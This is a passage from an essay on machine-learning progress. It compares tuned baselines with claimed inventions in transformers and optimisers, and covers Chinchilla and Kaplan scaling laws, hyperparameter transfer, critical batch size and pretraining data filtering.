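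The result applies to close relatives of the LSTM on small collections of text, where settings that prevent memorisation matter a lot. On a larger collection, the tuned LSTM and RHN tied. The transformer appeared in the same year, and it kept its advantage over the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer. They rebuilt each one in the same codebase, trained models of about 223 million parameters on 34 billion tokens, and kept the settings fixed in nearly every case. Most changes made no meaningful difference. SwiGLU and RMSNorm helped without slowing training, and expert layers helped by adding parameters. Deeper networks also did better but ran more slowly. The team asked the inventors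 of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and compared average accuracy on 12 tests. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to do harm and seven were indistinguishable from noise. Only two improvements remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%.

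These two studies are biased against new methods, whereas a comparison with an under-tuned baseline favors them. The shared settings suit the standard transformer, so a change that needs a different learning rate will look worse than it should. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the failed runs might have worked with other settings. The two studies show that most published changes don't improve the transformer without retuning, but some might still help after it. Comparing losses alone can also be misleading. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 percentage points.

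### Image networks

ResNet-50, a 2015 network with residual connections, was long the standard baseline in image recognition. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained it with a modern procedure without changing its architecture. It labelled 80.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 76% under the usual older procedure. Papers that had compared new architectures with the older figure had therefore credited those architectures with some gains that ResNet-50 could match with better training. However, not all of ResNet-50's improvement came from discoveries about existing methods, because the modern procedure included new optimisation methods as well as more varied training images.

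*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also started from a ResNet-50, which improved a great deal when trained with techniques developed for vision transformers. The researchers then copied other design choices from Swin, a leading vision transformer, but left out attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, could outperform Swin. Credit that had gone to attention therefore belongs partly to the training procedure and partly to a series of smaller architectural changes, most of which count as inventions relative to ResNet-50.

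Some fields had made less progress than their papers suggested. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can retrieve them. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) re-evaluated its methods. In *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated*, a news report on several such re-tests, Knight wrote that accuracy in image retrieval had not improved since 2006. Another study found that six of seven neural recommendation systems failed to beat simpler algorithms developed years earlier. The computer scientist Zico Kolter told reporters that researchers have more incentive to create and adjust a new algorithm than to tune an existing one, because tuning is harder to turn into a paper.

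### Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to replace them. The 1989 network had made 102 errors on 2,007 test images, and the rebuilt one made 82. Karpathy then added later techniques one after another.

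| Change, in order | Errors afterwards | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output and cross-entropy loss | 87 | Invention |
| AdamW optimiser | 72 | Invention |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel, with more training passes | 43 | Finding (broad reading) |
| Dropout and ReLU, with more training passes | 32 | Invention |

The shifted images account for 29 of the 50 errors removed (58%), and the inventions account for the rest. On the narrow reading, findings contributed almost nothing, because more passes over the original images made little difference by themselves. More data also helped the old network without any invention. With about 50,000 training images and 100 passes, it made 54 errors, and the later techniques reduced that to 24.

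These shares are rough, because a difference of five or ten errors could be due to chance on such a small test, and making the changes in a different order might have given different shares. Karpathy did not search for the best settings of the old optimiser, and he notes that very finely tuned gradient descent can work very well, so some of the 15-error reduction credited to AdamW may be due to tuning. Training took almost four times as long by the end, so the 60% drop in errors was not a gain at equal compute. Karpathy concluded that going much further would have required a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

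### How SGD, Adam and Muon update weights

Optimisers are a good test of the thesis because researchers have proposed so many of them and have recently compared them with unusual care.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with g estimated from a random batch of examples. With momentum, it keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, which smooths out the noise between batches:

m = βm + g

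new w = w − ηm

Here β is a number such as 0.9 or 0.98 that sets how long past gradients count.

Adam keeps running averages of both the gradient and its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new w = w − ηm/(√v + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's at 10, both weights move by about η at each step. Under SGD, the second would move 10,000 times as far as the first. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate step.

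Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the update along each of them. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

new W = W − ηUVᵀ

If M has a strength of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the update has equal strength in both, so the network also learns from the weaker signal. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow for a large matrix, so Muon approximates it with a short series of matrix multiplications. Developers still usually use AdamW for the token vectors and the output layer.

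Like Adam, Muon is an invention relative to SGD, because no learning rate or momentum value makes SGD rescale directions in this way.

### Tuned comparisons of optimisers

Muon has quickly become popular. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) summarises an early study that found Muon up to twice as efficient as AdamW.

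Wen and colleagues suspected that such figures came partly from weak baselines. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that helped, and repeated the process until no change helped. They then fitted formulas to the best settings and used the formulas to choose settings for the largest models. At one of the larger configurations, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search.

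Tuning the baseline mattered more than switching to a new optimiser. Many papers had used an AdamW recipe derived from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. No new optimiser was more than 1.4 times as efficient as the tuned AdamW. If the twofold and 1.4-fold gains multiply, the better learning rate accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on a log scale. But a developer who had already found a good learning rate would gain only from the new optimiser.

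Optimisers that work on whole matrices, including Muon and SOAP, beat the others in these tests. But their advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size it no longer improved scores on other tests. Wen and colleagues predict from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues dispute this decline. They tuned several optimisers on a 190-million-parameter model, then adjusted the settings for larger models using rules specific to each optimiser. Muon, SOAP and an older matrix method called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion. They also checked that halving or doubling the chosen settings did not help any of the optimisers,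 including AdamW.

This is good evidence that poor settings can eliminate Muon's advantage, although it doesn't prove that they did so in Wen's experiments. It also shows how an invention can depend on a finding. The 1.4-fold gain comes from the invention, since no AdamW setting produces it, but a developer without the right rule for larger models would get very little of it.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for another large benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and ranked the optimisers differently. At 720 million parameters, the best results came from AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, since Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, and partly to learning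 rates. Semenov and colleagues also found that adding weight decay made Muon much better, and that in long runs AdamW did better with β₂ at 0.999 than at the widely used 0.95.

The evidence from much larger models favours Muon, but the tests are less controlled. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with batches two or three times as large. This counts against the prediction that its advantage would vanish by 7 billion parameters. However, the researchers, who work at Nvidia, did not search for each optimiser's best settings. Instead, they matched the typical size of the updates, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. Benchmark scores were mixed. In the largest model, Muon, with batches twice as large as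 AdamW's, raised the average programming score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

The size of Muon's advantage depends on the resource being measured. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison on small models, Muon won all 20 paired tests at equal data, but AdamW won on language at equal training time because Muon's calculations took up more than half the time. A better implementation could remove much of that overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite work that brought it below 10%. AdamW was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. With one randomly chosen group of settings, the expected shortfall was 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon.

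Muon's benefit doesn't extend to every stage of training either. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on pretrained models. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and when each used its best rate, their loss curves were nearly identical. A developer who reused AdamW's rate for Muon would have wrongly concluded that Muon was much worse.

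### How far better settings can improve SGD

Researchers had long reported that SGD trains transformers badly, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold saving from replacing it with AdamW. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD works. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers. Adam did about equally well at every batch size. SGD was much worse than Adam with large batches but nearly matched it with small ones.

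The result held in larger models. SGD slightly outperformed Adam on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 850,000 updates with batches of only 16 sequences. The comparison may have favoured SGD a little, because the experimenters kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95, the value that Semenov and colleagues found worse in long runs.

At small batch sizes, better settings can give SGD most or all of Adam's benefit for the same number of operations. But small batches are impractical for training large models. The billion-parameter run processed about 16,000 tokens per update and took five days, at roughly two updates a second. At that rate, training on the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3-8B would take about 35 years. Larger batches let many chips share each update, but SGD makes poor use of large batches. Adam's main contribution at this scale may therefore be to let developers use more hardware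 at once, which fits Millidge's view that inventions remove obstacles to scale. A comparison at equal compute and small batch size would not measure that contribution.

### Which inventions survive

The gains from most claimed inventions shrink when researchers tune the baseline, and some disappear. SwiGLU, RMSNorm, expert layers and Muon have all kept an advantage in at least one controlled comparison. Re-tests give good reason to distrust large gains reported in individual papers, but they support the thesis less directly than they seem to. For example, a published comparison with a badly tuned AdamW exaggerates Muon's value. If a laboratory had already tuned its own AdamW, correcting that comparison doesn't reveal any progress from tuning there. Measuring how much progress came from better settings requires knowing which settings developers used before.

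Re-tests can also assess only the methods that researchers have thought to try. Rohan Anil, one of the researchers who adapted Shampoo to large networks, complains that the field searches for variants near known methods and leaves the original formulation unquestioned. The optimiser literature partly supports this. Khona and colleagues list ten recent variations on Muon, and many of the optimisers in Wen's benchmark are modified versions of AdamW. These gained less than 1.2 times on average after tuning. Muon itself is closely related to Shampoo, whose update reduces to UVᵀ if it uses only the current gradient, so a search near known methods can produce a useful invention. But if Anil is right, the small gains in these benchmarks partly reflect how narrowly people have searched, and are weak evidence about what a different formulation of training could achieve.

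## Rules found by studying how training scales

Laboratories rarely publish the settings they used before finding better ones, so outsiders can seldom measure how much the better settings helped. Model size and the amount of training text are exceptions, because developers published both for the main language models of 2020 to 2022. This makes compute-optimal sizing the easiest finding to examine in detail.

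### The best size for a given budget

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size and the third is the loss due to limited text. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

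With a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). The loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

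with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, a and b are both close to one half. The fitted formula gives 0.46 for a. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a in two ways that don't rely on the formula, by finding the best model size directly at many compute budgets, and got 0.50 and 0.49. A developer with a hundred times more compute should therefore train a model about ten times larger on about ten times more text. In practice this works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

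An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), had estimated instead that N should grow as C^0.73 and D as only C^0.27. With a hundred times more compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

In practice, developers favored model size over training text even more than the 2020 rule recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the rule, its developers should have used about 30% more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, but they used 10% less. This supports Gundlach's suspicion that the 3.7-fold estimate for resizing may be too low.

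### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. The table shows the formula's results for both models, calculated with the more precise exponents 0.3392 and 0.2849.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
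| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.032 relative to Gopher's, and its extra training text lowers it by 0.078. For Gopher, 1% more text would have reduced loss about 3.5 times as much as 1% more parameters. According to the same formula, a model with 38 billion parameters trained on 760 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about a third of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.9.

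That figure depends on the fitted constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the fit. Its corrected constants put a at 0.51, closer to the two direct estimates, and reduce the gain over Gopher to about 2.0. They also imply that Chinchilla was almost perfectly balanced, whereas the original constants imply it was still somewhat too large.

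Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Not all of this improvement came from resizing, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, kept a more precise copy of its weights and had a slightly different tokenizer. In a test at 680 million parameters, the optimiser and precision changes clearly helped on their own.

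A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of the sizing rule. With 10²¹ FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to the size their rule recommends, and a 4.74-billion-parameter one, close to what the 2020 rule recommends. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and depth-to-width ratio. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the first rule was wrong

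Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the Kaplan team's error. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs stopped before the learning rate had fallen. Two later papers tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the error. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from models early in their training.

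The first problem was that Kaplan's team left the embeddings, the table that stores a vector for every token, out of their parameter count because this made their curves cleaner. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculate that embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one. As models grow, the omitted share shrinks, so the counted size grows faster than the real size. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, removed the embeddings from the count and restricted it to the sizes in Kaplan's experiments. The best size then appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78. In five tiny models they trained, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

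*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original mistake and then corrected it in steps. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The exponents below are for the paper's larger collection of web text.

| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 |
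| Counting the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and β₂, with no decay | 0.50 |

During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best run for a small model. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past it, which made it look as though text requirements hardly grew with compute. The fixed batch size caused a similar distortion, because it left small models with only a few hundred updates. Kaplan's team had noticed the batch-size problem and corrected for it mathematically, which lowered their raw exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

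The two papers mostly agree, though Pearce and Song explain only the published exponent and do not identify the warmup problem. By the figures in the table, the miscount caused a little over a third of the error, and most of the rest came from badly chosen settings in small runs. Fixing the warmup and the tuning lowered the loss of the smallest models by up to 0.5 each but barely helped the larger ones. These mistakes, which mainly affected small models, therefore led to a sizing rule that did more harm as scale increased.

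Careful small experiments could probably have revealed the error years before 2022. Porian and colleagues recovered the right exponent with about the same compute as Kaplan's experiments. One set of scaling runs plus the search for settings used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of Gopher's training compute. Their job was easier because they already knew which answer to look for. Still, their result weakens Byrnes's explanation that the error lasted partly because the massive runs that exposed it were expensive.

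The rule of 20 tokens per parameter isn't exact, either. Hoffmann and colleagues got exponents of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code. Porian and colleagues cite two other teams whose best ratios differed from 20, and they suggest that repeated text may explain one of the differences.

### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule minimises the cost of training alone. A developer who serves a model to many users also pays about 2N FLOPs for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model that has trained for longer can be cheaper over its lifetime. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fix the loss and choose N and D to minimise

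6ND + 2N × (tokens served)

If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens with it, the best choice is to train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, which reduces total compute by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%.

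Developers have gone much further than this.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of text to active parameters in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

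Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 37 billion parameters trained on 750 billion tokens would have roughly the same predicted loss as Qwen3-8B for about a tenth of the training compute. But it would need almost five times as much compute per token to run, so Qwen3-8B's savings would offset its extra training compute after it had served about 27 trillion tokens. The real break-even point is probably later, because Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts.

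Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a large model succeeds 30% of the time. A model a quarter of the size that succeeds 20% of the time can make four attempts with the same compute, which gives it a 59% chance of at least one success. Roberts, Cho and colleagues added the number of attempts to the scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and fitted it to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. The best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule implies and were trained on far more text. They also trained new models of this kind, which beat Chinchilla-style ones even after fine-tuning. However, the tasks were simple, and extra attempts help a user only if there is a way to pick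 out the correct answer.

Measured by training compute alone, this shift would look like a step backwards, because Qwen3-8B was trained with about ten times more compute than its predicted loss requires. The studies that attribute about a sixth of progress up to 2023 to findings use this kind of measure. They leave out whatever developers have since saved by choosing model sizes to suit how people use them.

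### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can realistically try 50 learning rates on a small model but not on one that takes months to train. Reusing the small model's best rate usually fails because the best rate falls as networks get wider.

A unit in a neural network adds up signals from n other units. Its initial weights are random, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. But training moves each weight in a direction that reduces the error, so the n changes reinforce one another and their combined effect grows as n. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, which must therefore shrink as 1/n to change the unit's output by the same amount in a wider network. If the best learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, it should be about 0.000125 at a width of 8,192.

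Maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed, applies this reasoning to the whole network. It sets the learning rate and the size of the initial weights separately for each type of layer, so that every layer changes by a useful amount at any width. The best settings then stay nearly constant as the network widens, so a developer can tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) used a simple rule of this kind, lowering the learning rate in proportion to width as the model was enlarged. DeepMind's choices followed a similar pattern even without the full method. Chinchilla was half as wide as Gopher, with the same number of layers, and its maximum learning rate was 2.5 times as high.

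Whether this is a finding or an invention depends on what the earlier method allowed. Most of the rules only set numbers already in training programs, such as initial weight sizes and learning rates, but a program with a single learning rate for the whole network must be modified to follow them. The full version also multiplies the network's output by a constant and changes the number that attention scores are divided by. Both look like changes to the computation, though a developer can reproduce the effect of the output multiplier by adjusting the initial weights and learning rates. Katie Everett and colleagues reported in 2024 that settings also carry over under ordinary parametrisation if each layer has the right learning rate.

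That result is a reason to call the gain a finding, like the gains from hyperparameter optimisers. But it is an unusual finding, because Yang and Hu derived the rules from a mathematical analysis of very wide networks rather than fitting them to many training runs.

Researchers more often find such rules by fitting them to experimental results. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models with up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the results, and checked the predictions on a model with 901 million. Their batch sizes agreed fairly well with those from a similar study by DeepSeek, but the learning rates differed by a factor of two to three, perhaps because the teams used different weight decay. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the model's developers also fitted their own rules for learning-rate schedules and batch sizes.

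It's hard to say how much compute such rules save. They save little if the developer would have guessed well anyway, but a whole run's compute if a large run would otherwise have failed. The rules can also make an invention more useful, as they did for Muon.

### The critical batch size

A gradient estimated from a few examples is noisy. A bigger batch averages out some of the noise, so each update makes more progress, but once the estimate is accurate, additional examples add little. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which the benefit of adding examples starts to level off.

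For a given target loss, let S_min be the smallest possible number of updates and E_min the smallest possible number of training examples. Kaplan and colleagues confirmed for language models an earlier rule relating both to the batch size B:

updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where B_crit = E_min/S_min. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. With batches four times larger, it needs only 1.25 times the minimum number of updates but five times the minimum number of examples. The developer would finish in fewer steps but use 2.5 times as much compute. With batches a quarter of the critical size, the two figures swap places.

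In Kaplan's experiments, the critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size. It was about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3, so a developer can spread training over more chips as the model improves. This is clearly a finding, and much of its value is in saving time rather than compute. It lets a developer predict whether adding chips will shorten a run or mostly waste electricity.

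Porian and colleagues found that performance got worse below a certain batch size, whereas the rule implies that very small batches are slow but always efficient. Raising Adam's β₂, which makes the optimizer average squared gradients over more updates, reduced the harm. They suggest that more tuning might reduce it further, so the disagreement may again come from a setting that nobody had adjusted.

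### When text is scarce

The sizing rules assume that a developer can always get more text. If text runs out before compute does, the developer can train the model on the same text several times. Developers have long done this with small, high-quality sources. For example, Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. But if the text is repeated too many times or the model is too large, the model begins to memorise the training text, and its loss on new text rises.

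*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text, mainly 200 million tokens, and unlimited compute. Stronger regularisation (settings such as higher weight decay that discourage memorisation) made larger models reliably better again. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters grew, and the value the curve approached gave an estimate of the best loss the text could support.

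Ensembles lowered that limit further. An ensemble is a group of independently trained models whose predictions are combined. Combining repetition, regularisation, larger models and ensembles made 200 million tokens as useful as about a billion tokens (5.17 times as many) under the baseline recipe. The fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more text. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. In a separate test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and the methods reduced the amount of text needed by a factor of 17.5.

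Repetition, weight decay and model size are settings, so their share of the 5.17-fold saving counts as a finding. Combining the predictions of several models is a very old technique, but it adds computation, and training one model to imitate others changes what that model is trained to predict. The 5.17-fold figure doesn't separate these contributions. It also compares estimated limits that no actual model reached, at a scale thousands of times smaller than modern training runs. The methods save text by using more compute, so they would not count as a compute-equivalent gain at all.

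Repetition also helps when only one kind of text is scarce. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* studies models fine-tuned on a small specialised dataset. Mixing some of the original general text back in improved the result, and the researchers searched for the best proportion at each model size. On the broad reading, this also counts as discovering a property of an existing method.

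### Surprising properties with little practical use

Researchers have also discovered many properties of neural networks that have led to little or no measurable gain. Four of them have attracted a lot of attention.

Double descent is an exception to the old advice that a model should not be too large for its data. As a network grows, its error on new examples can fall, then rise around the size at which it can just fit all its training examples, and then fall again. *Omnigrok* (2022) notes that similar curves can appear as researchers increase the amount of data, the length of training or the regularisation. The discovery helped explain why very large networks work, but developers were already building them. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes the mechanism as not yet fully understood. Double descent also matters little for a language model that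 sees most of its text only once, because the model never comes close to fitting that text exactly.

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, removed most of its weights, reset the rest to their original starting values and trained it again. The smaller network often did as well as the full one, and they compared its starting values to a winning lottery ticket. Developers might save most of the compute by training only the smaller network, but the original method had to train the full network first to find it, usually several times, and so used more compute than it saved. The idea led to a lot of research on removing weights from trained networks, which can reduce the compute needed to run them.

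Grokking occurs when a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Davies and Langosco (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, show this in a network learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network soon gets almost every training example right while doing no better than chance on new ones, and much later it solves those too. They suggest that both grokking and double descent arise because networks learn some patterns faster than others. *Omnigrok* derives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling the weight decay would halve the delay. This rule would be useful if ordinary training involved such delays. Researchers have reported grokking during the pretraining of large language models, but this has not yet led to an established change in how developers train them.

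The edge of stability concerns the relation between the learning rate, η, and the curvature of the loss. If the loss near its minimum is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, a step of gradient descent changes w to (1 − ηh)w, so w grows without limit when h is more than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, training should become unstable once the curvature passes 200. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that, when networks train on all their examples at once, the curvature often rises to about this threshold and stays there. The loss jumps up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. This contradicted the usual theory, which assumed a learning rate small enough to keep the curvature well below the threshold. Developers had already found by experiment that larger rates worked, so the discovery explained their practice more than it improved it.

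The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of double descent, grokking or lottery tickets in many real applications, and that explaining each one separately may be an inefficient way to advance the field. It says these phenomena still have some value as test cases for broader theories. Maximal update parametrisation gives some support to that view, because it shows that a general theory of training can eventually produce usable settings.

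### What makes a discovered property useful

The rules that saved compute all concern settings that developers must choose for any training run, such as model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size. A formula that links these settings to the loss immediately helps developers choose them better. The edge of stability also involves the learning rate, but relates it to curvature, which developers have no direct reason to care about.

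Whether a small experiment can guide a large one also matters. Porian's experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters predicted Chinchilla's best size to within 15%. With lottery tickets, by contrast, a developer must finish the large run before learning which small one would have been enough. Kaplan's rule shows the danger of extrapolating, but it also shows that correcting a systematic error in such a rule can bring a twofold or threefold gain.

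This contrast weakens the broadest version of the thesis. Studying existing methods produces many true discoveries, but only some make training more efficient. Those that do are mostly measurements of how the best settings change with scale, and they come from tests designed to guide a decision. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the four phenomena became famous for being surprising, whereas developers adopt a useful rule about learning rates and stop discussing it.

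Double descent and grokking may become relevant to the settings language-model developers choose if they run short of text. Both occur when a network can memorise its training data, a situation developers avoided while they had plenty of new text. Training repeatedly on scarce text makes memorisation possible again, and the 5.17-fold saving came partly from the same kind of regularisation that shortens grokking in small experiments.

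## Better data for an unchanged algorithm

A developer can often improve a model a great deal by changing only which text it is trained on, while keeping the architecture, optimiser, settings and number of tokens the same. The rules for sizing a model don't account for this, because they treat every token of training text as equally useful. Several researchers think that changes to the training text account for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress.

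### How a training corpus is made

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program first removes each page's layout code and keeps the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did this for everything archived before 2023 and got a pool of 240 trillion tokens.

Developers then discard most of this text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measures how much text various filters leave in a random sample of the pool.

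| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Keep only English | 28.2% |
| Drop pages that repeat themselves | 45.3% |
| Require at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| All these rules and some similar ones (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a trained classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

Deduplication removes copies of the same page, which a model might otherwise memorise. The classifier is a small program that learns to tell good text from ordinary web text and then scores every page. For DCLM-Baseline, the examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a collection of instructions with model answers. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes another approach, in which a large language model rates some pages and a smaller model is trained to predict its ratings.

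Filtering takes little compute compared with a large training run. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language-model classifier takes about 6,000 hours on H100 chips, five times as long as training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A simpler classifier takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs.

Choosing a good classifier takes trial and error. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple found that a classifier with 75% accuracy selected slightly better training text than one with 82% accuracy. Developers therefore judge text by training models on it. Wang and colleagues cut the computation for each test from 1,200 chip-hours to 110 by training a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the text they wanted to judge.

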